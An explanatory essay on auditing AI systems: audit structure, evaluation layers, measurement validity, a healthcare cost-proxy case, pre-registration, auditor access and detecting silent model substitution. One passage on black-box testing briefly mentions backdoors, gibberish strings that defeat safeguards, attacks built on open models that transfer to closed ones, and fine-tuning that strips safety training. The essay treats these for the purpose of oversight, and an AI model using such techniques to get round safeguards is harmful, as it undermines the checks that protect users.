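# Auditing AI systems: methods and standards of evidence for models, user interaction and whole systems

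## What an AI audit is and the three levels it can examine

An AI audit is a structured check of a claim about an AI system against stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned opinion on whether the claim holds. Regulators use audits to check whether a system complies with the law, developers use them to find risks before customers do, and buyers use them to decide how far to trust a product. AI auditing borrows from financial accounting, workplace safety and experiments on discrimination, but its own rules are not yet settled.

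That gap now matters in practice. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. No standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article from September 2026. The accord behind the pledge also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so the complaint is not disinterested, but it is accurate.)

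### Claim, criterion, evidence, opinion

Every audit has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The criterion is the rule or threshold for deciding whether the claim holds. The evidence is whatever the auditor gathers by testing, observing, reading or interviewing. In the opinion, the auditor judges how well the evidence supports the claim and states the limits of that judgement.

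Suppose a company says that its chatbot gives reliable answers about vaccines. Nobody can check this claim until "reliable" is defined by a criterion, such as that at most 2% of answers to a representative set of questions contain a statement that medical reviewers judge false. The reviewed answers are then the evidence, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the chatbot met the criterion, for which version and for which kinds of question. The threshold should be set before the test, because an auditor who picks it after seeing the results can pass almost any system. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends setting the threshold in advance and disclosing the audit's methods, its assumptions and the version examined.

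An evaluation is a single measurement or test, and an audit usually draws on several. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines evaluation as "the practice of measuring AI system performance or impact". Some evaluations are exploratory, such as open-ended probing for faults. In a directed evaluation, the tester picks a target such as a risk of harm, defines something observable to stand for it, measures that, and judges the result against a baseline such as "safe enough". The last step involves a value judgement, so even a single test is never purely technical. An audit may also use evidence that testing outputs cannot provide, such as internal documents or how a company makes release decisions.

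Assurance has the loosest meaning of the three words. In accounting it means the confidence that a check gives to people who rely on a claim, and also the business of providing that confidence. Bogen found that writers on AI sometimes treat audit, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable and sometimes as distinct, though "audit" and "assurance" usually imply some independence. This inconsistency matters because people who call for audits often want different things. Some want a developer to show that it meets a defined list of requirements, such as having the risk-management system that the EU's AI Act requires. Others want measurements of disparities in outcomes that somebody could later challenge under civil rights law. These two aims require different tools and evidence.

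### Who does the auditing

An internal auditor works for the company that built the system. A commissioned auditor is an outsider whom the company hires. A fully independent auditor, such as a regulator, academic or journalist, chooses the questions and publishes without asking the company's permission. Bogen's scale of low, medium and high independence roughly matches these three types. The rating depends on who decides which systems the inquiry covers, which questions the auditor may ask, and what becomes public.

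Auditors with low independence can still be useful. Internal auditors have privileged access, can catch problems while they are still easy to fix, and leave records for later scrutiny. Commissioned auditors can lend credibility if they are reasonably indifferent to the result. That condition is easy to break, and Desai gives the examples of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design and a narrow but favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Auditors with high independence face no limits on scope or on how they describe their findings, but they often have only the access available to the public.

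Access and independence therefore tend to conflict. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a way to have both by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire are described as "external", but they will be commissioned auditors.

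### Two older practices and their evidence

Social scientists have run audit studies since the 1950s. The researcher sends out people or applications that match in every respect but one, assigns that feature at random, and compares how others respond. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only whether the name sounded white or black. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) applied the same concern to software, showing that systems for classifying faces by gender were markedly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. In this tradition, evidence means a measured difference in how a system treats comparable cases. The auditor doesn't need the auditee's cooperation and often wants to expose something.

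Financial auditing grew from shareholders' need to check on managers. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and the first professional bodies of accountants formed soon after. Safety auditors later took up a related task, first in factories and then in aviation and food, checking that businesses follow their own policies and the law. They compare records, procedures and interviews with a written standard, and depend on the auditee for nearly all of this evidence. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" (1997) and argued that it mainly produces comfort.

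Each tradition can produce evidence that the other cannot. An outsider who submits matched applications can show that a hiring model marks down women, but not why it does so or whether anyone at the company would have noticed. An insider can read minutes and interview staff to establish that the company has a bias committee that meets every month, and still not know whether the model marks down women. AI auditing has inherited both approaches, and the researchers who test outputs have had little to do with those who review procedures.

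Safety engineers have learned that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or from the way people handle the equipment. Relatively few come from a broken part, so an inspector who tests every component separately can miss the cause.

### Three layers, with misinformation as the example

Weidinger and colleagues based their 2023 framework on that lesson. It has three layers of evaluation: the system's capability, the interaction between the system and people, and the system's impact on the society, economy or environment around it. Each layer adds context that the one before it lacks, and this context matters when evaluating harms such as misinformation.

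Tests at the capability layer measure how often the system produces false statements. An evaluator can compare its output with reference sources such as Wikipedia, or run a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). TruthfulQA, for example, measures how often a model gives false answers it learned by imitating human writing. These tests are easy to repeat, but they go out of date as knowledge changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also count falsehoods that could not mislead anyone, such as Weidinger and colleagues' example of a video of a cat scuba diving.

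Testing whether a falsehood deceives anyone belongs to the human interaction layer and requires human participants. Experimenters can test whether people recognise false content, or measure their opinions after exposure to it. The results depend on who is using the system, what they already believe, and whether the product marks its content as synthetic. Marking can also have unwanted effects. Research on news suggests that when some items carry a warning label, people find the unlabelled ones more believable. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the same happens with AI output, which counting false sentences would not reveal.

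The systemic impact layer concerns whole populations. An evaluator might track public trust in the news media, or how much of what people read is false synthetic material. These outcomes depend heavily on circumstances outside the product, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions and whether people listen to them. Some harms can be detected only at this level because they are too small to see in any single user. Researchers can forecast population-wide effects before release, but they can measure them only after many people have used the system for a while, which is late for anyone deciding whether to release it.

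Weidinger and colleagues stress that evaluators can work on all three layers at once, that the boundaries between layers are gradual, and that no layer ranks above another. A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next.

### A second division: governance, model and application

Jakob Mökander and co-authors instead divide audits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by what the auditor inspects. A governance audit examines the procedures, lines of responsibility and risk management of the company that develops the model. A model audit tests the model itself before release. An application audit examines a particular product built on the model.

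The two divisions cross, because an auditor can ask about any of the three layers while inspecting any of the three objects. For a chatbot that answers health questions, the crossings look like this:

| | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Does the company measure false answers before each release, and who can stop a release? | Does it study how users act on the answers? | Does it collect reports of harm and respond to them? |
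| Model audit | How often does the bare model state falsehoods? | Do volunteers in an experiment believe them? | Forecasts only, since the public does not yet use the model |
| Application audit | How often does the finished product state falsehoods, with its search tool and filters switched on? | Do the product's actual users believe them and act on them? | Do false beliefs spread where many people use the product? |

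The 2023 framework alone does not cover the top row. Weidinger and colleagues treat governance structures as something a broader audit may consider in addition to evaluation. The division by object also has a gap, because an effect on public trust may come from dozens of products together, and an audit of any one of them would miss it.

The White House accord shows the ambiguity that results when nobody specifies what an auditor should examine. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that under the September text, an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's internal controls are working, which describes a governance audit. The December statement, which The Jerusalem Post quotes in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the auditor "monitor model safety", which sounds much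 more like testing the model. An audit firm could do either job well without doing the other.

For practical purposes, the two schemes combine into three levels of evidence. Model-level evidence concerns the trained model's outputs or internal workings, without real users. Interaction-level evidence shows what happens when people use the system. System-level evidence covers the deployed system, the organisation that runs it, the organisation's procedures and the population the system affects, so it includes both governance and systemic impact.

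### What would make auditing a measurable practice

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that there is still no mature way to test generative AI. In their view, fixed benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly, and case-by-case audits rarely scale. They write that a science of evaluation needs theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent and generalisable results, and steady refinement of both.

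Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. It needs attention with generative systems because they can give different answers to the same question.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. The 2023 framework describes a failure of construct validity under the name "internal validity", a term that in experimental science more often refers to whether a study supports a conclusion about cause and effect. Researchers had measured harmful stereotyping by the word pairs that a model associates, but some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could score badly for making a harmless association. Such a test may still be perfectly reliable, giving the same wrong result each time.

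External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A chatbot that does well on short, tidy questions in English may do worse with a worried parent who writes in another language and keeps changing the subject.

A confidence interval is a range around a measured figure that reflects how much the figure could have varied by chance from sample to sample. If reviewers find 3 false answers among 100 from the vaccine chatbot, the observed rate is 3%, and a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 8.5%. If reviewers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 30 false answers among 1,000, the rate is still 3%, but the interval narrows to roughly 2.1% to 4.3%. If the criterion is a maximum rate of 2%, the small sample is too imprecise to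 show whether the chatbot meets it, while the large one gives good grounds for saying that it fails. The interval doesn't account for errors caused by asking the wrong questions.

The 2025 proposal asks for more than good instruments. It draws three lessons from older fields, the first being that metrics need to be tied to real-world performance. Drug makers test in stages before approval, and health agencies keep collecting reports afterwards. Reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. By December 2023, AI evaluators had done little of this. Fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of human interaction, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

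Metrics also have to change as people learn more. Car safety first focused on driver error, then came to include how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later extended to pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a similar process for AI that writes computer code. If monitoring shows that the code runs but users misunderstand and misapply it, evaluators should also start testing whether people can read the code.

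The remaining lesson concerns institutions and shared norms, which cost money. In the United States, a 1966 law set up the forerunner of today's road safety agency, which tests vehicles and has forced the recall of millions of defective ones. The AI field can build on cheaper measures that already exist. Developers who fill in a model card, a standard template for describing a model, are asked to report results separately for different groups of people, and this practice spread with the template. But testing has become expensive. Researchers could run the previous generation of language tests on a laptop in a few hours, whereas a single run of HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

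This argument rests on history, and the authors accept that the comparison with cars and drugs is imperfect. A car has one main purpose and a drug has a stated use, but developers deliberately leave generative systems open to almost any use, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure.

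## Turning a claim about an AI system into something measurable

Political scientists have for decades measured concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should borrow political scientists' approach. They adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, in which a designer moves from a background concept to a systematised concept, then to measurement instruments, and finally to measurements.

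### From a broad idea to a number

The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. At this stage the phrase covers every group and every idea of what counts as demeaning, and the designer has chosen only a topic.

To reach a systematised concept, the designer chooses among those meanings and ties the choice to something observable. The designer might pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and search research in sociolinguistics and social psychology for wording that demeans people, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Each pattern of wording becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The designer also needs a rule for combining the counts. Simple addition gives a comparison with vermin the same weight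 as a comparison with furniture, which some people may well dispute. The designer makes all these choices before anyone writes code or hires a rater.

Measurement instruments are the procedures and tools that produce the counts. The designer decides who reads the outputs. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know things that outsiders miss, and crowdworkers (people paid small sums online for short tasks) cost least but need more training. The designer also writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and tests them in a pilot.

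The measurements are the numbers obtained by applying the instruments to a set of outputs. Their meaning depends on which outputs were included, so the designer has to specify a population and a way of sampling from it. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* that the context of use and the metric need to be defined as explicitly as the concept. For example, a count of demeaning phrases in replies to polite questions is weak evidence of how often they appear in replies during a heated argument.

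### Two tests with the same name

AI developers often build an instrument to measure a broad idea without first defining the idea precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, provide only a high-level definition of a stereotype. Both depend on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding of the term. One worker may count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not. The two benchmarks can therefore give conflicting results for the same model even if neither has a bug in its code.

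Memorisation, the tendency of a model to reproduce passages from its training data, can also be defined in several ways. One definition counts any training text that the system reproduces, however it is used. A narrower one counts only text that an adversary can recover efficiently. Evaluators also have to choose a minimum length, perhaps 30 or 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), and decide whether a translation counts. A model whose longest repeated passage is 40 tokens fails with a 30-token minimum but passes with a 50-token one. The lay summary of *Position* warns that a definition of memorisation may not match the ones that matter for copyright infringement, so a passing result could be useless to a court.

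Meera Desai, Sang Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked how common such mismatches are. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose rankings were unusable, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. For benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly built, because bias may have several parts that vary independently. But a buyer can't assume that a model that did well on one bias benchmark would do well on another.

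### Evidence that a test measures the right thing

An auditor who relies on a test should ask what evidence supports its construct validity. The easiest evidence to get is face validity, which means that the test looks reasonable to someone who reads it. Face validity is useful, but it is subjective and weak evidence.

A measure has content validity if its definition includes the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and the instrument follows that definition. Statistics computed from the test's own scores will not reveal a missing pattern, so the auditor has to ask people who know the subject. In the example of demeaning text, a colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs, or people with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational". The instrument can also fail to follow the definition because of a bug, such as one that drops an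 indicator from the total.

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, seems to lack discriminant validity. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). This is a problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

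Tests can also agree because they share a format. In the same data, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as sharing a concept did. Part of the overlap with reasoning may come from general ability, which helps a model on almost any test and which the analysis did not remove. Even so, the method can support a test's label as well as cast doubt on it. OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, matched its own label far better than any of the capability labels the researchers tried.

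An audit's claim is usually about the system in use, and a score that predicts nothing outside the test cannot support it. For many audits, I would therefore put evidence of prediction first if it were not so rare.

If demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, for instance, outputs that score high for demeaning text should draw more complaints than outputs that score low. If they don't, either the definition or the instrument is flawed. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a different instrument built on the same definition, which helps to show which of the two is flawed.

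Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on a test's scores. If a developer suppresses everything the test flags, the system may refuse to help members of a group write about their own lives. This failure tends to appear only after a company has adopted the test, so the auditor should check for it again then. No fixed amount of evidence makes a test valid enough, and a test needs more evidence when the stakes are higher.

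### How often benchmark designers supply this evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword, which left 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, leaving 522 for 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second reviewer then sorted the answers into standard categories.

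The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to check consistency. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is moderate, so the percentages are better read as approximate.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily available data supplied all the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions in another 27.0%. Relying on such data can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

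Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. An auditor who picks a published benchmark therefore has a roughly even chance of finding an argument that it measures what its name suggests. The review left out tests that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

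A limited test can still support a limited claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are wary of treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A clear example of a badly chosen measure comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools that produce such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool with a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

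The background concept was need for extra care. The developer measured it as total medical spending in the coming year, which the software predicted from past insurance claims without using race. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so an auditor who accepted spending as the criterion could have found little wrong with the software.

The algorithm failed when judged by patients' health. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients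 are.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the original study tested that change separately, by training new models. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions.

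Spending was an understandable target for the developer to choose, because the programmes aim partly to save money, spending data is easy to obtain, and the rest of the industry used the same target. Human review undid little of the damage. Doctors had a say in enrolment, but 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

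### Splitting one claim into three

Suppose a company wants an audit of the claim "this assistant is safe to offer the public for deciding where to seek care". "Safe" needs a definition first. Here it means that the assistant does not lead people with emergencies to seek help too late, and does not send many others to hospital needlessly. The second condition matters because an assistant could meet the first by sending everyone to hospital. This definition leaves out privacy and advice about medicines, and the auditor should mention both omissions in the opinion.

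"The public" also needs a definition. If the company has only English-speaking adults in mind, it should narrow the claim to them. The table splits the claim across the three levels of evidence. Its numbers are illustrative, and clinicians would have to justify the real ones.

| | Model | Interaction | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant recognises emergencies from a full written description | People choose suitable care about as often with the assistant as without it | Offering the assistant does not delay emergency treatment, and the provider responds to serious errors |
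| Population | 1,000 emergency and 1,000 non-urgent cases, sampled at random from a health line's anonymised records | 2,000 adults who resemble the public in age, schooling and first language | All residents of the pilot regions for a year |
| Measure | Share of emergencies in which the advice is less urgent than a panel of doctors recommends; share of non-urgent cases sent to hospital | Share of people who choose the panel's level of care in a scenario they act out | Average time from first symptoms to hospital for strokes and heart attacks; share of serious reports that a clinician reviews within two days |
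| Comparison | Nurses who read the same descriptions | People assigned at random to their usual sources of advice | Regions chosen by lot to receive the assistant a year later |
| Pass threshold | The 95% interval for missed emergencies stays below 3%, and the assistant sends at most 5 percentage points more non-urgent cases to hospital than the nurses do | The 95% interval for the difference excludes a drop of 5 points or more | The 95% interval excludes an added delay of 10 minutes or more, and clinicians review at least 95% of serious reports on time |

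Setting thresholds in advance also lets auditors work out how large a study has to be. With 1,000 emergencies, the assistant can miss at most 19 and still pass, by the Wilson formula. If about 60% of people choose correctly in both groups, testing the interaction claim takes at least about 740 people per group. With fewer, the confidence interval would be too wide for the assistant to pass. Such a study is feasible, since researchers at Oxford have already run a randomised trial of chatbots on medical scenarios.

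The system column is the hardest to fill in. Government AI institutes agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but how to do so is still an open question. The auditor should also decide beforehand how to combine the three results. Under the definition above, the assistant has to pass all three, so a high model score cannot make up for users choosing worse care.

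### Who chooses the criteria

The thresholds in the table contain value judgements. Allowing fewer missed emergencies usually means sending more people to hospital unnecessarily, which takes up their time and crowds emergency departments. We can describe that trade-off using medical evidence, but the evidence doesn't determine how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to avoid one missed stroke.

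The company knows its product and what can be measured at reasonable cost, but it has an interest in making the test easy. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that providers should not define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. They also want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before it is released. The EU's AI Act encourages such participation in its fundamental-rights assessments only "where appropriate".

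Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that the objective of a system is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification hides this. This is their reply to the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave public policy to others, though they agree that auditors should not replace legislators or courts. The health-care case supports them. Somebody had decided to use spending as a measure of need, and checking the software against its specification would not have tested that decision.

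The four-step framework is a practical way to divide the work. Patients can argue about which harms "safe" should cover without knowing how to build a classifier, but they would struggle to find that choice in scoring code. For a public health service, a regulator is best placed to set the definition and the tolerable error rates, after hearing from patients and clinicians. The auditor can then choose the instruments, and the company can comment on feasibility without having a veto. Where no regulator has set criteria, the auditor should report who did and which alternatives they rejected.

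### Registering the plan before testing

Evaluators can still change agreed criteria once results arrive. Pre-registration guards against this by having them deposit a time-stamped plan before collecting data, which readers can later compare with the report. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice after researchers had withheld unfavourable results or tried one analysis after another until a result looked impressive. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) see similar incentives in AI, where a developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system does well.

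The protocol has six phases. Evaluators set goals and success criteria, choose methods and write a project plan, then register all of this before the main data collection. They can still change course or explore something unexpected as long as they disclose it, and after the analysis they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The registration can stay private or go to a trusted third party, which is useful when a public plan would let the company prepare for the questions.

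A dishonest evaluator could run the tests first and register afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026, and committed to testing later models that met fixed conditions. Six models qualified. Nobody could have seen their results beforehand, because the models had not been released when the protocol was registered. An auditor could likewise register criteria for the next version of a product.

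Few evaluators pre-register their tests yet. *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting template, has a field for pre-registration, and *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* reports that a check of 635 benchmarks found it filled in for none of them. That paper promotes a tool that would make such commitments checkable, so a lack of pre-registration helps its case. Pre-registration also can't fix a bad definition, and *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes that it doesn't guarantee construct validity. The health-care software would have honestly passed a pre-registered test of how well it predicted spending, but the test would still have relied on a bad definition.

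The registered plan also has to identify the system precisely. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the experimenters locked their full specification before generating any data and recorded the exact version of each model. After every call, their software checked the returned identifier against the recorded one and stopped the run if they differed.

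## Getting access and confirming which system is being tested

After defining the claim and the criteria, an auditor needs access to the system, and the kind of access limits what the audit can conclude. The auditor also has to check that the system being tested is the one customers use.

### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs, as any customer can. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the activity inside the model, and permission to fine-tune it (train it a little further). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access between these two, such as seeing the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such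 as training data, source code and internal test results, and the people who can explain it.

| Access | Conclusions it can support | Conclusions it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The version under test gave false answers to 3% of these questions. This prompt gets round the safeguards. | No prompt gets round the safeguards. The model would be harmless without its filters. The company did not know about the fault. |
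| White-box | A little fine-tuning brings back an ability that safety training had suppressed. The fault lies in the model and not in a filter. | Customers receive this model. The company chose its training data responsibly. |
| Outside-the-box | The training data contained illegal images. The company found the fault in March and released the product in April. | The finished model behaves well, or badly, in a particular way. |

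Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Such tests can reveal faults, but passing any finite number of them doesn't prove that there are none unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and the strings of apparent gibberish that defeat some safeguards. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, which makes the search for faults far more efficient. Researchers used full access to an open model to build attacks that turned out to be among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed.

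Fine-tuning helps auditors check whether a model has lost a dangerous ability. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, so a model that refuses every request in a black-box test may still have the ability.

Casper and colleagues also consider a chatbot that might adjust its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike, although techniques for reading that activity are still imperfect.

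In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data, procedure and architecture can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. An auditor therefore cannot tell from these alone how the finished model behaves, whereas its outputs are direct evidence. Black-box tests also don't expose trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the tests when the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

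Testing how an AI system behaves reveals nothing about what its developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the weighting earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

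Both papers argue that some audits need more than black-box access, so they disagree less than the first one's title suggests. Cen and Alur want the auditor to work out which extra evidence a particular test requires, and they doubt that auditors often need full access to the development process. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. The access an auditor needs should depend on the claim the audit is meant to support. Black-box access is enough to estimate the vaccine chatbot's error rate, but not to support a claim that a model cannot do something or never will.

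Giving auditors more access creates more risk for the developer. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Stolen weights could help a competitor or a criminal, and training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, therefore favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Developers also have less defensible reasons to limit access, because an auditor who sees more may find weak performance or poor risk management that exposes the company to lawsuits.

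### When customers get a different version

Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice holds only if the auditor and the customers reach the same system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights at lower precision. A provider may also divert requests to another model at busy times without meaning to deceive anyone. Even with the same weights, new hidden instructions can change how a product behaves. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with unauthorised or faulty instructions three times, and the company blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.

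In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months to look for unannounced changes. They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per hosted model every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. Two of the providers they contacted would not give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, so these changes in behaviour do not prove that a provider substituted a model.

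### Comparing outputs

The easiest way to check which system is being tested requires no help from the provider. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the system known to be genuine, then calculates the distance between the two sets of replies. To see whether chance could explain that distance, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates the distance between the groups each time. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the random ones, the service and the copy probably differ.

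Comparing text in this way often misses small differences. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish full-precision models from quantised ones, the classifiers did no better than chance. The comparison of pooled replies also failed when 20% of the provider's replies came from a quantised model. It flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

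*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make the whole batch of replies more or less surprising. The auditor therefore corrects for any shared shift, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations above the model's typical level of surprise. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

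An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. When one reply in ten came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, it failed to detect the previous release of the same model even with 400 requests.

This test requires the claimed model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model. An outsider can still check whether a closed model's behaviour has changed over time. For their monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two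 periods. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned these probabilities. Where they are available, an auditor can record a baseline during the audit and compare later values with it. The comparison shows whether the service has changed since the audit, but it doesn't identify the model that was audited.

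### Hashes and secure hardware

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the company publishes the hash of its weights and the auditor computes the same hash from the file under test, the two files are identical. The check takes little computation, and software distributors have used it for decades. The check should cover the hidden instructions, filters and serving code as well as the weights, because a change to any of them can alter the product.

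A matching hash doesn't show which file the company's servers are running. A version identifier like the one the physics experimenters checked after every call doesn't show this either, because the provider's own software supplies it.

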